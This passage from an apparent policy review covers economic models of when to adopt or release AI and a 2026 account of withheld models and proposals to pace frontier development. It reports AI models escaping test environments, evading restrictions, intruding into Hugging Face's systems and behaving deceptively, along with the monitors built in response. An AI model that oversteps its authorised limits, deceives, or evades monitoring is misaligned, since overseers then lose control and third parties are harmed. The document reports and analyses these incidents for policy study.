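| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 15 months |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 33 months |
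| Study showing a 52% higher death rate among smokers, 1954 | First warning on American cigarette packs, 1966 | 12 years |

California acted quickly compared with governments regulating tobacco, but AI also changes faster than lung disease develops. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, METR's earlier estimate, it grows more than fourfold in the 15 months between the veto and the new law. At the more recent rate of three and a half months, it grows about twentyfold. Amodei thinks governments' measures as of June 2026 were at least a year behind. A legislature that starts drafting only after it has evidence will be regulating models that developers have already replaced.

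One option is to pass the law before the evidence arrives, since legislating is slow. The newsletter Transformer noted that Bommasani and his 2024 co-authors, despite their insistence on evidence, had proposed a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses, which closely resembles an if-then commitment. A legislature could enact such a blueprint by creating an agency with the power to test and block models, and by specifying which findings would trigger the use of that power. Amodei's warning about rigid requirements is a reason to let the agency work out the details of the tests, but not a reason to delay creating it. California could have passed such a law in 2024 without assuming that any existing model was dangerous. Unlike a company's promise, the law would also have bound competitors, and it would not have let the company under test decide whether its own model had crossed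 the threshold.

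## Economic models of adopting AI while its dangers are unknown

In the older option-value models, the decision-maker could learn just by waiting. AI may be different, because some of its dangers could appear only once people use it. Since 2023 economists have built models of AI adoption around this question, and much of their disagreement about how fast to adopt AI comes from different assumptions about how people learn of its dangers.

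### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have an undiscovered disastrous use. If it does, the disaster happens at a random date, and from then on the technology does more harm than good. The damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, and some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back.

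Each year without a disaster makes a planner more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, the planner starts with a 20% belief in the danger, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. The planner starts with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. A sector should switch once the technology's present advantage exceeds

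belief in the danger × 5% a year × chance of being stuck × value of everything lost afterwards.

The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies the formula to two rates of improvement for the new one.

| Years without disaster | Belief in the danger | Sectors that should have switched, new technology improving 2.6% a year | Same, improving 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
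| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Oddly, the better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. The planner discounts the future at 4% a year, so a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so a few years' delay forfeits little of their value. When the damage is smaller than the benefits, a better technology should spread faster.

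Companies left alone would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax at the same rate for every sector can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which may be wrong. For instance, spreading disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

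Their result depends on the assumption that knowledge arrives at the same speed whether everybody uses the technology or nobody does. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that early use might speed up learning. The decades of delay also depend on a guess about when a disaster would happen. If it would happen after 5 years on average instead of 20, the wait for full adoption in the 2.6% case falls from about 43 years to 21.

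### Learning from use

Gans (2024) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose models of safety research came up earlier.) In the model, a planner decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so the harm can't be discovered in that period if AI isn't used.

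Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period, and that harmful AI also does damage of 70, for a net loss of 60. If the planner cannot learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 10/70, or about 14%. At 20%, the average loss is 4 per period. But if the planner can try AI for one period and withdraw it if it proves harmful, the average loss of 4 in the first period is followed by an 80% chance of a benefit of 10 in the second. The trial's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. With these numbers, a trial is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 25%.

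If the planner can't reverse adoption, the best choice is often to adopt AI in only part of the economy.

| Chance of harm | Adoption with no prospect of learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 10%, the prospect of learning leads an optimistic planner to be more cautious and keep AI out of a quarter of the economy in case the news is bad. At 15%, it makes a mildly pessimistic planner bolder, because a partial trial may be reassuring enough to justify wider adoption. At 20%, the trial would do too much lasting damage to be worthwhile.

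Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about a technology arrives whether or not people adopt it, which Gans calls "lab learning". This kind of learning is therefore never a reason to adopt faster, and it is a reason to go slower when adoption is irreversible. Gans thinks a laboratory can detect a technology's direct effects but will often miss harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students will stop making an effort or find better ways to learn.

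Developers have learned about some dangers by releasing models and about others through testing. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and discovered that people used it for medical spam, but developers can measure hacking ability on simulated networks. Whether learning about a danger requires release therefore depends on the danger. Gans's argument is persuasive for harms that start small and stop when the developer withdraws the model. It gives little support to publishing a model's weights, and none to a trial whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

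Preparing for a harm can partly replace learning whether it will occur. Gans suggests a digital library of historical records, with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people couldn't pass off AI forgeries as old documents. If forgeries would then do little damage, there is less reason to adopt a technology early to find out whether people will make them.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to adopt AI for its own use, and adds a small pilot to the usual options of deploying and waiting. Rapid progress can make a pilot more attractive and full deployment less attractive, since a company that fully deploys may be stuck with an outdated system. But a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The model leaves out rivals and harm to the public.

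### When developers are more optimistic than everyone else

Economists' usual remedy for harm to third parties is a tax equal to the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper first circulated in 2023, shows why this may not work for AI. In the paper, a developer can release an AI model to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. A test with more users is more likely to reveal how harmful the model is. The developer sincerely thinks the model is safer than the rest of society thinks it is.

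One version of the tax makes the developer pay for any damage its models cause. This works perfectly if everybody agrees on the odds. But if society puts the chance of a given harm at 20% and the developer puts it at 2%, the developer expects to pay only a tenth of what society expects the harm to cost, so it releases models it shouldn't. Limited liability makes this worse, because a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe.

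In the other version, the developer pays in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of the harm. This corrects most of the problem, but an optimistic developer still tests on too many people because it expects good results and so overvalues the test. In one form of the model, a developer that overestimates the ratio of the test's benefits to its costs by a factor of two tests the product on four times as many people as it should. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but the developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic, since that would lower its tax.

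Limiting the number of users avoids the problem. The regulator decides how many people may take part in the test, looks at the results, and then approves the model or has it withdrawn. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer more optimistic than society will want at least as many users as the limit allows.

This argument requires a regulator that can estimate the risk better than the developer can. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well if the developer knows much more. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also finds that liability after the fact often outperforms restrictions beforehand. AI developers probably do know more about their models than regulators do, but they also have a motive to be optimistic, and they couldn't pay for the largest harms.

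Guerreiro and colleagues report that people once found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about its risks to society, and they cite Claude Mythos Preview as proof that one would. The case only partly fits their model, because Anthropic said it restricted the release to give defenders time. Their two-stage policy also works only if a release can be reversed. When it can't, they conclude that the regulator should simply allow the release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise.

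### A speed limit that follows the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo model both kinds of learning at once in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026). Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) covered only learning from use. In the newer model, a company raises a technology's level step by step, which can mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. The level can never go down. The company learns as the level rises and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

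An adaptive speed limit is a maximum level for each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets it at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information.

Their first theorem is that no other combination of caps, taxes and subsidies guarantees society a better result than the speed limit, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator's own best plan, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always does at least as well as that plan, which the company follows if it goes up to the limit. If the company stays below the limit, it has either learned something bad or sees an advantage in waiting for more evidence, and anything that makes a risk-loving company hesitate gives society even more reason to hesitate.

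The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. If the technology advances in a finite number of steps, then among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never later have reason to replace. Under any other, the regulator could later do better by changing the rules, and a company that foresaw this could act to influence the change.

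A tax can fail to stop companies at the limit, or it can stop them too early. Suppose the regulator wants a service to have no more than a million users this year and charges $100 million for exceeding that number. A company that expects to earn $1 billion from the extra users will pay, and the regulator doesn't know how much the company expects to earn. If the regulator instead taxes each user below the million, a company with a safe and useful product may stop at half the number the regulator was willing to allow. Paying companies to reach the limit is no better, because it discourages them from stopping when they learn something bad. A cap prevents companies from exceeding the limit and doesn't interfere below it.

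The guarantee is worst-case only over what the company might know or want. To set the limit, the regulator still needs its own probability that the technology is harmful and its own estimate of the gains and losses. Regulators who disagree about those will set different limits, so the theorem doesn't settle the disputes that lead people to maximin or minimax regret. The regulator also has to measure the level, and parameter counts are a poor guide to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

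Their result still holds if time also allows people to make a dangerous technology safe, for instance through safety research, and this possibility adds to the reasons for going slowly. But with hindsight they call the 2023 pause letter premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. That judgment relies on later evidence, so it doesn't show that the letter was unreasonable when people signed it.

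### Counting the lives lost to delay

All these models treat delay as a loss of output, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the lives lost. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, and assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring medicine that stops ageing. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

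People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If nobody aged and the death rate stayed at that of healthy 20-year-olds, they would have about 1,400. If the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never, and a failure would kill everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance of failure. This holds for any x below 97%. If medicine developed by superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33%.

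The choice looks different when safety research can lower the risk during a delay. Bostrom's basic assumptions imply that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research shrinks the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
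|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow research makes waiting pointless, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest delays come in between.

Bostrom then supposes that safety research goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. Under that assumption, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gives a similar reason for preferring a pause in 2026 to one in 2023. Both arguments depend on how productive late research is compared with early research, which nobody has measured. Bostrom's strategy also requires a developer to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. He acknowledges that a badly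 run pause could do more harm than good.

When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on their results, so he would launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. He starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass brings the average down to about 20%, before counting any improvement in the system. But such tests can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

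Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its moral assumptions predetermine its answer. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and mostly only the length and quality of their lives. Suppose we also value humanity's survival at F extra years of life for each living person, and ignore other threats to that survival. The highest acceptable risk is then 1,360/(1,400 + F), which is 97% when F is zero, 49% when F is 1,400, 12% when F is 10,000, and just over 1% when F is 100,000. The result depends almost entirely on F, which can't be determined from medical evidence.

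Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but that it was worth working out because it could be one component of a more plausible view. An introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that one would need to weigh other important factors before saying which timeline is best. That is a fair defence of the exercise, although the surgery comparison reads like advice. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom takes it as advice and calls the accelerationism it argues for abhorrent.

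Some objections apply even if only living people count. Those people may care about their children's future and the world's survival. Bostrom agrees that concern for children favours a longer wait, but adds that concern for elderly parents favours a shorter one. Another critic pointed out that a failure could leave people alive in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Others asked why superintelligence had to save the lives, when research on ageing might save many of them with less risk. Bostrom accepts that progress on ageing would justify a longer delay.

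People who dislike gambling with what they already have should also be more cautious. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner with a realistic aversion to risk who chooses on behalf of humanity. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and might give up the technology if the risk couldn't be removed. The conclusion about giving it up reverses only if extra wealth can increase well-being without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

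An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. So the people deciding when to launch may prefer an earlier date than the public does, even if everyone agrees on how large the risk is.

### When a rival may release first

The original release example, in which releasing at once is worth 6 and waiting for the truth is worth 8, left out rivals. Suppose that a rival will release the same model at the end of the waiting period with probability r, whatever the evidence shows. If the model is harmless, this changes nothing, because the first developer would release it anyway. If it is harmful, which has a probability of 0.2, the public suffers the loss of 60. Waiting is then worth

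8 − 0.2 × 60 × r = 8 − 12r.

This is more than 6 only if r is below one in six, so a delay that was clearly right for a lone developer is wrong for one that thinks a rival has even a 20% chance of releasing the model anyway.

The threshold is harder to meet with several rivals. A single rival can have a release probability of up to 17%, but if there are three rivals acting independently, each must be below about 6%, and if there are five, below 4%. OpenAI had more than five potential rivals of this kind by August 2019, although GPT-2 could do much less harm than the model in the example.

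Waiting is worth more if people can use the time to prepare. If preparation halves the damage from a harmful model, the threshold for r doubles to one in three. Even if a rival is certain to release the model, waiting is better when preparation prevents more than five-sixths of the damage.

These figures count the effects on everybody. A developer that collects all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm would value immediate release at 10 + 8 − 1.2 = 16.8 and waiting at 8, so it would release even without a rival. Competition adds the fear of losing the market and the excuse that somebody else would have released the model anyway.

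Rivals can also push each other to neglect safety while they are still building AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can increase the danger. Information about one another's progress can also increase it, because it shows teams when taking fewer precautions will win the race.

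Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a similar model, in which a disaster costs an unsafe company its prize. Suppose skipping precautions makes a company twice as fast, and the prize is large compared with the cost of safety. The companies would be better off collectively if they all took precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above 50%. But if each copies the most profitable strategy, they all end up skipping precautions unless the risk exceeds 83%. When the risk is between 50% and 83%, every company would gain from a rule requiring them all to take precautions. Counting harm to the public, which the calculation leaves out, would justify such a rule at much lower risks.

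Coordination helps by lowering r. If two developers agree to release the model only if it proves harmless, and both keep the agreement, waiting is worth the full 8 again, compared with only 2 without an agreement when r is one half. Even an imperfect agreement is enough if it brings the chance of a breach below one in six. Sharing test results may also lower r somewhat without any agreement, because a rival that has seen good evidence of harm may hold back for its own reasons. Evidence about harm is safer to share than news about who is ahead, because knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous.

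An agreement or law also needs somebody who can detect a breach. Bova and colleagues studied private inspectors licensed by a government, and found that paying them only for catching unsafe companies is self-defeating. Once companies behave well, inspectors have nothing to catch and stop investing in good tests, so the companies go back to taking risks. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying inspectors except when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. Even good inspectors have no authority over a developer in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, so r can't fall below that developer's chance of releasing the model.

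## Withheld models and the call to slow down in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back in 2026, and by September senior people at both companies wanted the whole industry to slow down. They had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Some of it came from tests, and some from incidents in which models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

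In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear gain in finding flaws. The restriction therefore kept a dangerous ability from attackers, but its benefit to defenders was less certain.

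Two months after the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as the first public model in the Mythos class. The model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could tighten or loosen these safeguards as it learned from use.

Days earlier, Anthropic had published an article on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its systems. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. It suggested a global arrangement, loosely modelled on nuclear arms control, that would require the leading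 developers to show they had stopped, but gave few details.

### The model that kept trying

OpenAI made its first such decision of the summer internally, about a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using the model under monitoring, it often looked for ways around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case it got out of its test environment and posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only inside the company.

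OpenAI paused access because its existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. By 20 July it had seen no serious evasion for several weeks.

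This is a good example of option value. The first step was small and reversible, it revealed something that tests had missed, and OpenAI changed its plans as a result. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that the model had posted, but it couldn't fully undo the leak, because other people in the same public competition had already seen them and six later record-setting entries built on them. The leak was harmless, but it happened before any release, so a rule covering only released models would not have applied.

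### A training pause and a shelved model

More serious incidents followed. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. The Chinese business news service Yicai (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own tests that month. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both companies had acted on the internet without authorisation, possibly deceptively.

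Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* on 7 August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI chose to strengthen its protections without waiting for proof, as Anthropic had done when it faced the same uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early results on Astra as evidence of growing risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest deployment models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Pausing training made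 sense because the models had caused trouble before their release.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. According to Yicai, it wanted an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. In early September, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra only a limited release because of its hacking ability.

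The August measures apparently weren't enough. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) describes a broader halt to training from 20 September, after a model again got out of its test environment, but it is an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge and so is weak evidence for the details. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters cited OpenAI's statement that the model had fallen short of its safety bar, and a Wall Street Journal report that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

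OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore delayed customers' access to a better model by weeks, a minor drawback if the faults were as described. OpenAI could also easily reverse the decision, since it still had the weights. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether each model met it.

### Proposals for pacing

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes this from a pause, defining pacing as choosing how fast development goes and slowing down when institutions can't keep up. Leicht also complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve in practice, so opponents attack policies that supporters don't want and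 supporters promise benefits that may not arrive.

The AI Futures Project had tried to answer that question within a week of the letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for the US government.

| Option | Rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies stop improving their best models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Useful only as a stopgap |
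| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, for example | Limits spending on capability, which is only a rough guide to danger |
| Older models only | Companies may use a model for AI research only after a wait, perhaps nine months from the end of its training | Limits one source of danger |
| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors check that each company's existential risk stays below a limit, such as 1% a month | Relies on subjective estimates and takes longer to prepare |

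The second option would leave at most 5% of compute for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from passing off capability research as safety research. A company that cheated would be giving its new methods to its competitors.

Lifland and colleagues think a well-run risk ceiling would be best, because companies could move faster whenever they found a safer way. But a company that stayed at a ceiling of 1% risk per month for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe. With three such companies, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 30% if their risks were independent.

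The project later developed the compute option in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay a rapid burst of AI self-improvement by about a year. They thought this was probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and wanted governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

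Company leaders joined the call to slow down in September. OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) on 6 September. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and thought nobody was ready for it. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling as needed, but couldn't solve the problem alone. Also on 6 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a human worked, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026).

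Amodei followed six days later with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but feared what a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

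- Each leading company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

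Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported that xAI founder Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down.

### Five principles and a six-week delay

By the end of November, outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and the White House had recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei then proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lifland quotes and discusses most of them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

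1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Every leading company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
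5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Companies that complied with the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

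The waiting period is a practical version of the speed limits economists have studied in theory. Amodei wants it because AI's role in research has no obvious point where it becomes dangerous. Companies have used models for years to write routine code, and the other extreme would be a system that designs its successor without human understanding. A fixed wait gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next, without anyone having to say exactly where the danger begins.

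*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would also try a 14-day waiting period. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Lifland's estimates of how much time such measures would gain are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies keep applying these periods as AI takes over more of the research.

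| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day waiting period | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week delay gains little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The delay may still do some good if Anthropic uses that time to protect the model's weights, which nobody can recover after a theft.

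Under Gan's central assumption, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. At that rate, two extra months of delay would remove about 16% and a year about 65%. These are rough estimates, and they assume that companies would spend the time on safety research and that it would be as productive as Gan assumed.

### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting an AI company design the rules for its own industry. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors, under threat of heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by Anthropic can't force it to do anything. They would also work beside people earning far more, and many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks they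 are more likely to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

The November proposals partly address this by making evaluators compulsory and giving the government power to block a model, but they leave open who would pay the evaluators. Karpf also argues that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Some of the proposals would do so, because Anthropic already does much of the testing they would require, but the 60-to-90-day wait would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

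In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects an AI law to become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may resist.

### Racing while warning

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement on 18 November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February. The signers disagreed on many issues, and included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

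Amodei argues in his defence that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei also concedes a company can set an example without being in the lead. This weakens the case for racing, though a company too far behind would lack influence and advanced models to study.

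Anthropic's conduct supports both sides. It delayed a training run, but Lifland estimates that this sets back its progress towards dangerous capabilities by only a few days. It also went public that month, and Karpf had remarked in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone the listing. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors don't seem to have expected the measures to cost much.

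### Rivals that will not wait

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can reasonably hope that no rival will release an equally dangerous model within six weeks, but not within a year. A company acting alone can therefore risk only short delays, and longer ones need a law that also binds its competitors.

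One objection to slowing down is that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra compute does the work of additional researchers, so the United States could slow down and still move faster later. This advantage would shrink if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips failed. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to copy and fewer advances to steal.

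These replies are fairly convincing for a delay of some months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

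### Whether the danger is overstated

The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) uses GPT-2 as an argument against the people who once withheld it. It recalls that some people now at Anthropic were worried in 2019 about a model that today "seems quaint, not dangerous". The post accepts that they may be right this time, but notes that a pause would suit Anthropic, because its billions in revenue would keep coming in.

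A false alarm in 2019 is only weak evidence about these people's judgment, since the model and the evidence are so different. The point about revenue is better, but it applies less well to OpenAI, which was growing more slowly than Anthropic and, according to Yicai, had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter. A company in that position has strong reasons to release its models.

A company that withholds a model also has reasons to hide a failure. Yicai reported online suspicions that safety pauses were marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a dangerous model from a disappointing one when the company publishes only its own conclusions. Embedded evaluators could help if they were free to report what they saw. But the intrusions were not marketing claims, and a UK government institute had observed some of the worrying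 behaviour in its own tests.

### What had changed since GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI had listed possible misuses but had not stated what finding would stop the release. By 2026, developers could test hacking on simulated networks, compare the results with written thresholds, and study real intrusions. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a poor result could stop a release. The tests still had gaps. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's persistence only by using the model, and with Astra it had to act on a danger it couldn't rule out.

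Developers who withheld models in 2026 had no more time before others caught up than OpenAI had with GPT-2, which two students reproduced about six months after it was announced. Models of the Mythos class cost vastly more to train, which rules out students but not well-funded companies. Z.ai had a model nearly as good at hacking four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and the weights of Z.ai's model soon became public.

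Time gained by waiting was easier to use in 2026 because people knew what they were preparing for. OpenAI used its pause over its long-running model to develop specific tests and safeguards, and ended the pause only when they seemed to work. Its two-week training pause in August was less successful, given the further trouble in September.

The benefit of restricting Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Early access may have helped defenders find some of the flaws that researchers disclosed in October, but finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment showed that attackers can exploit a flaw before then. Anthropic's training delay lasts until at least January, so it is too early to tell whether the company will use those weeks well.
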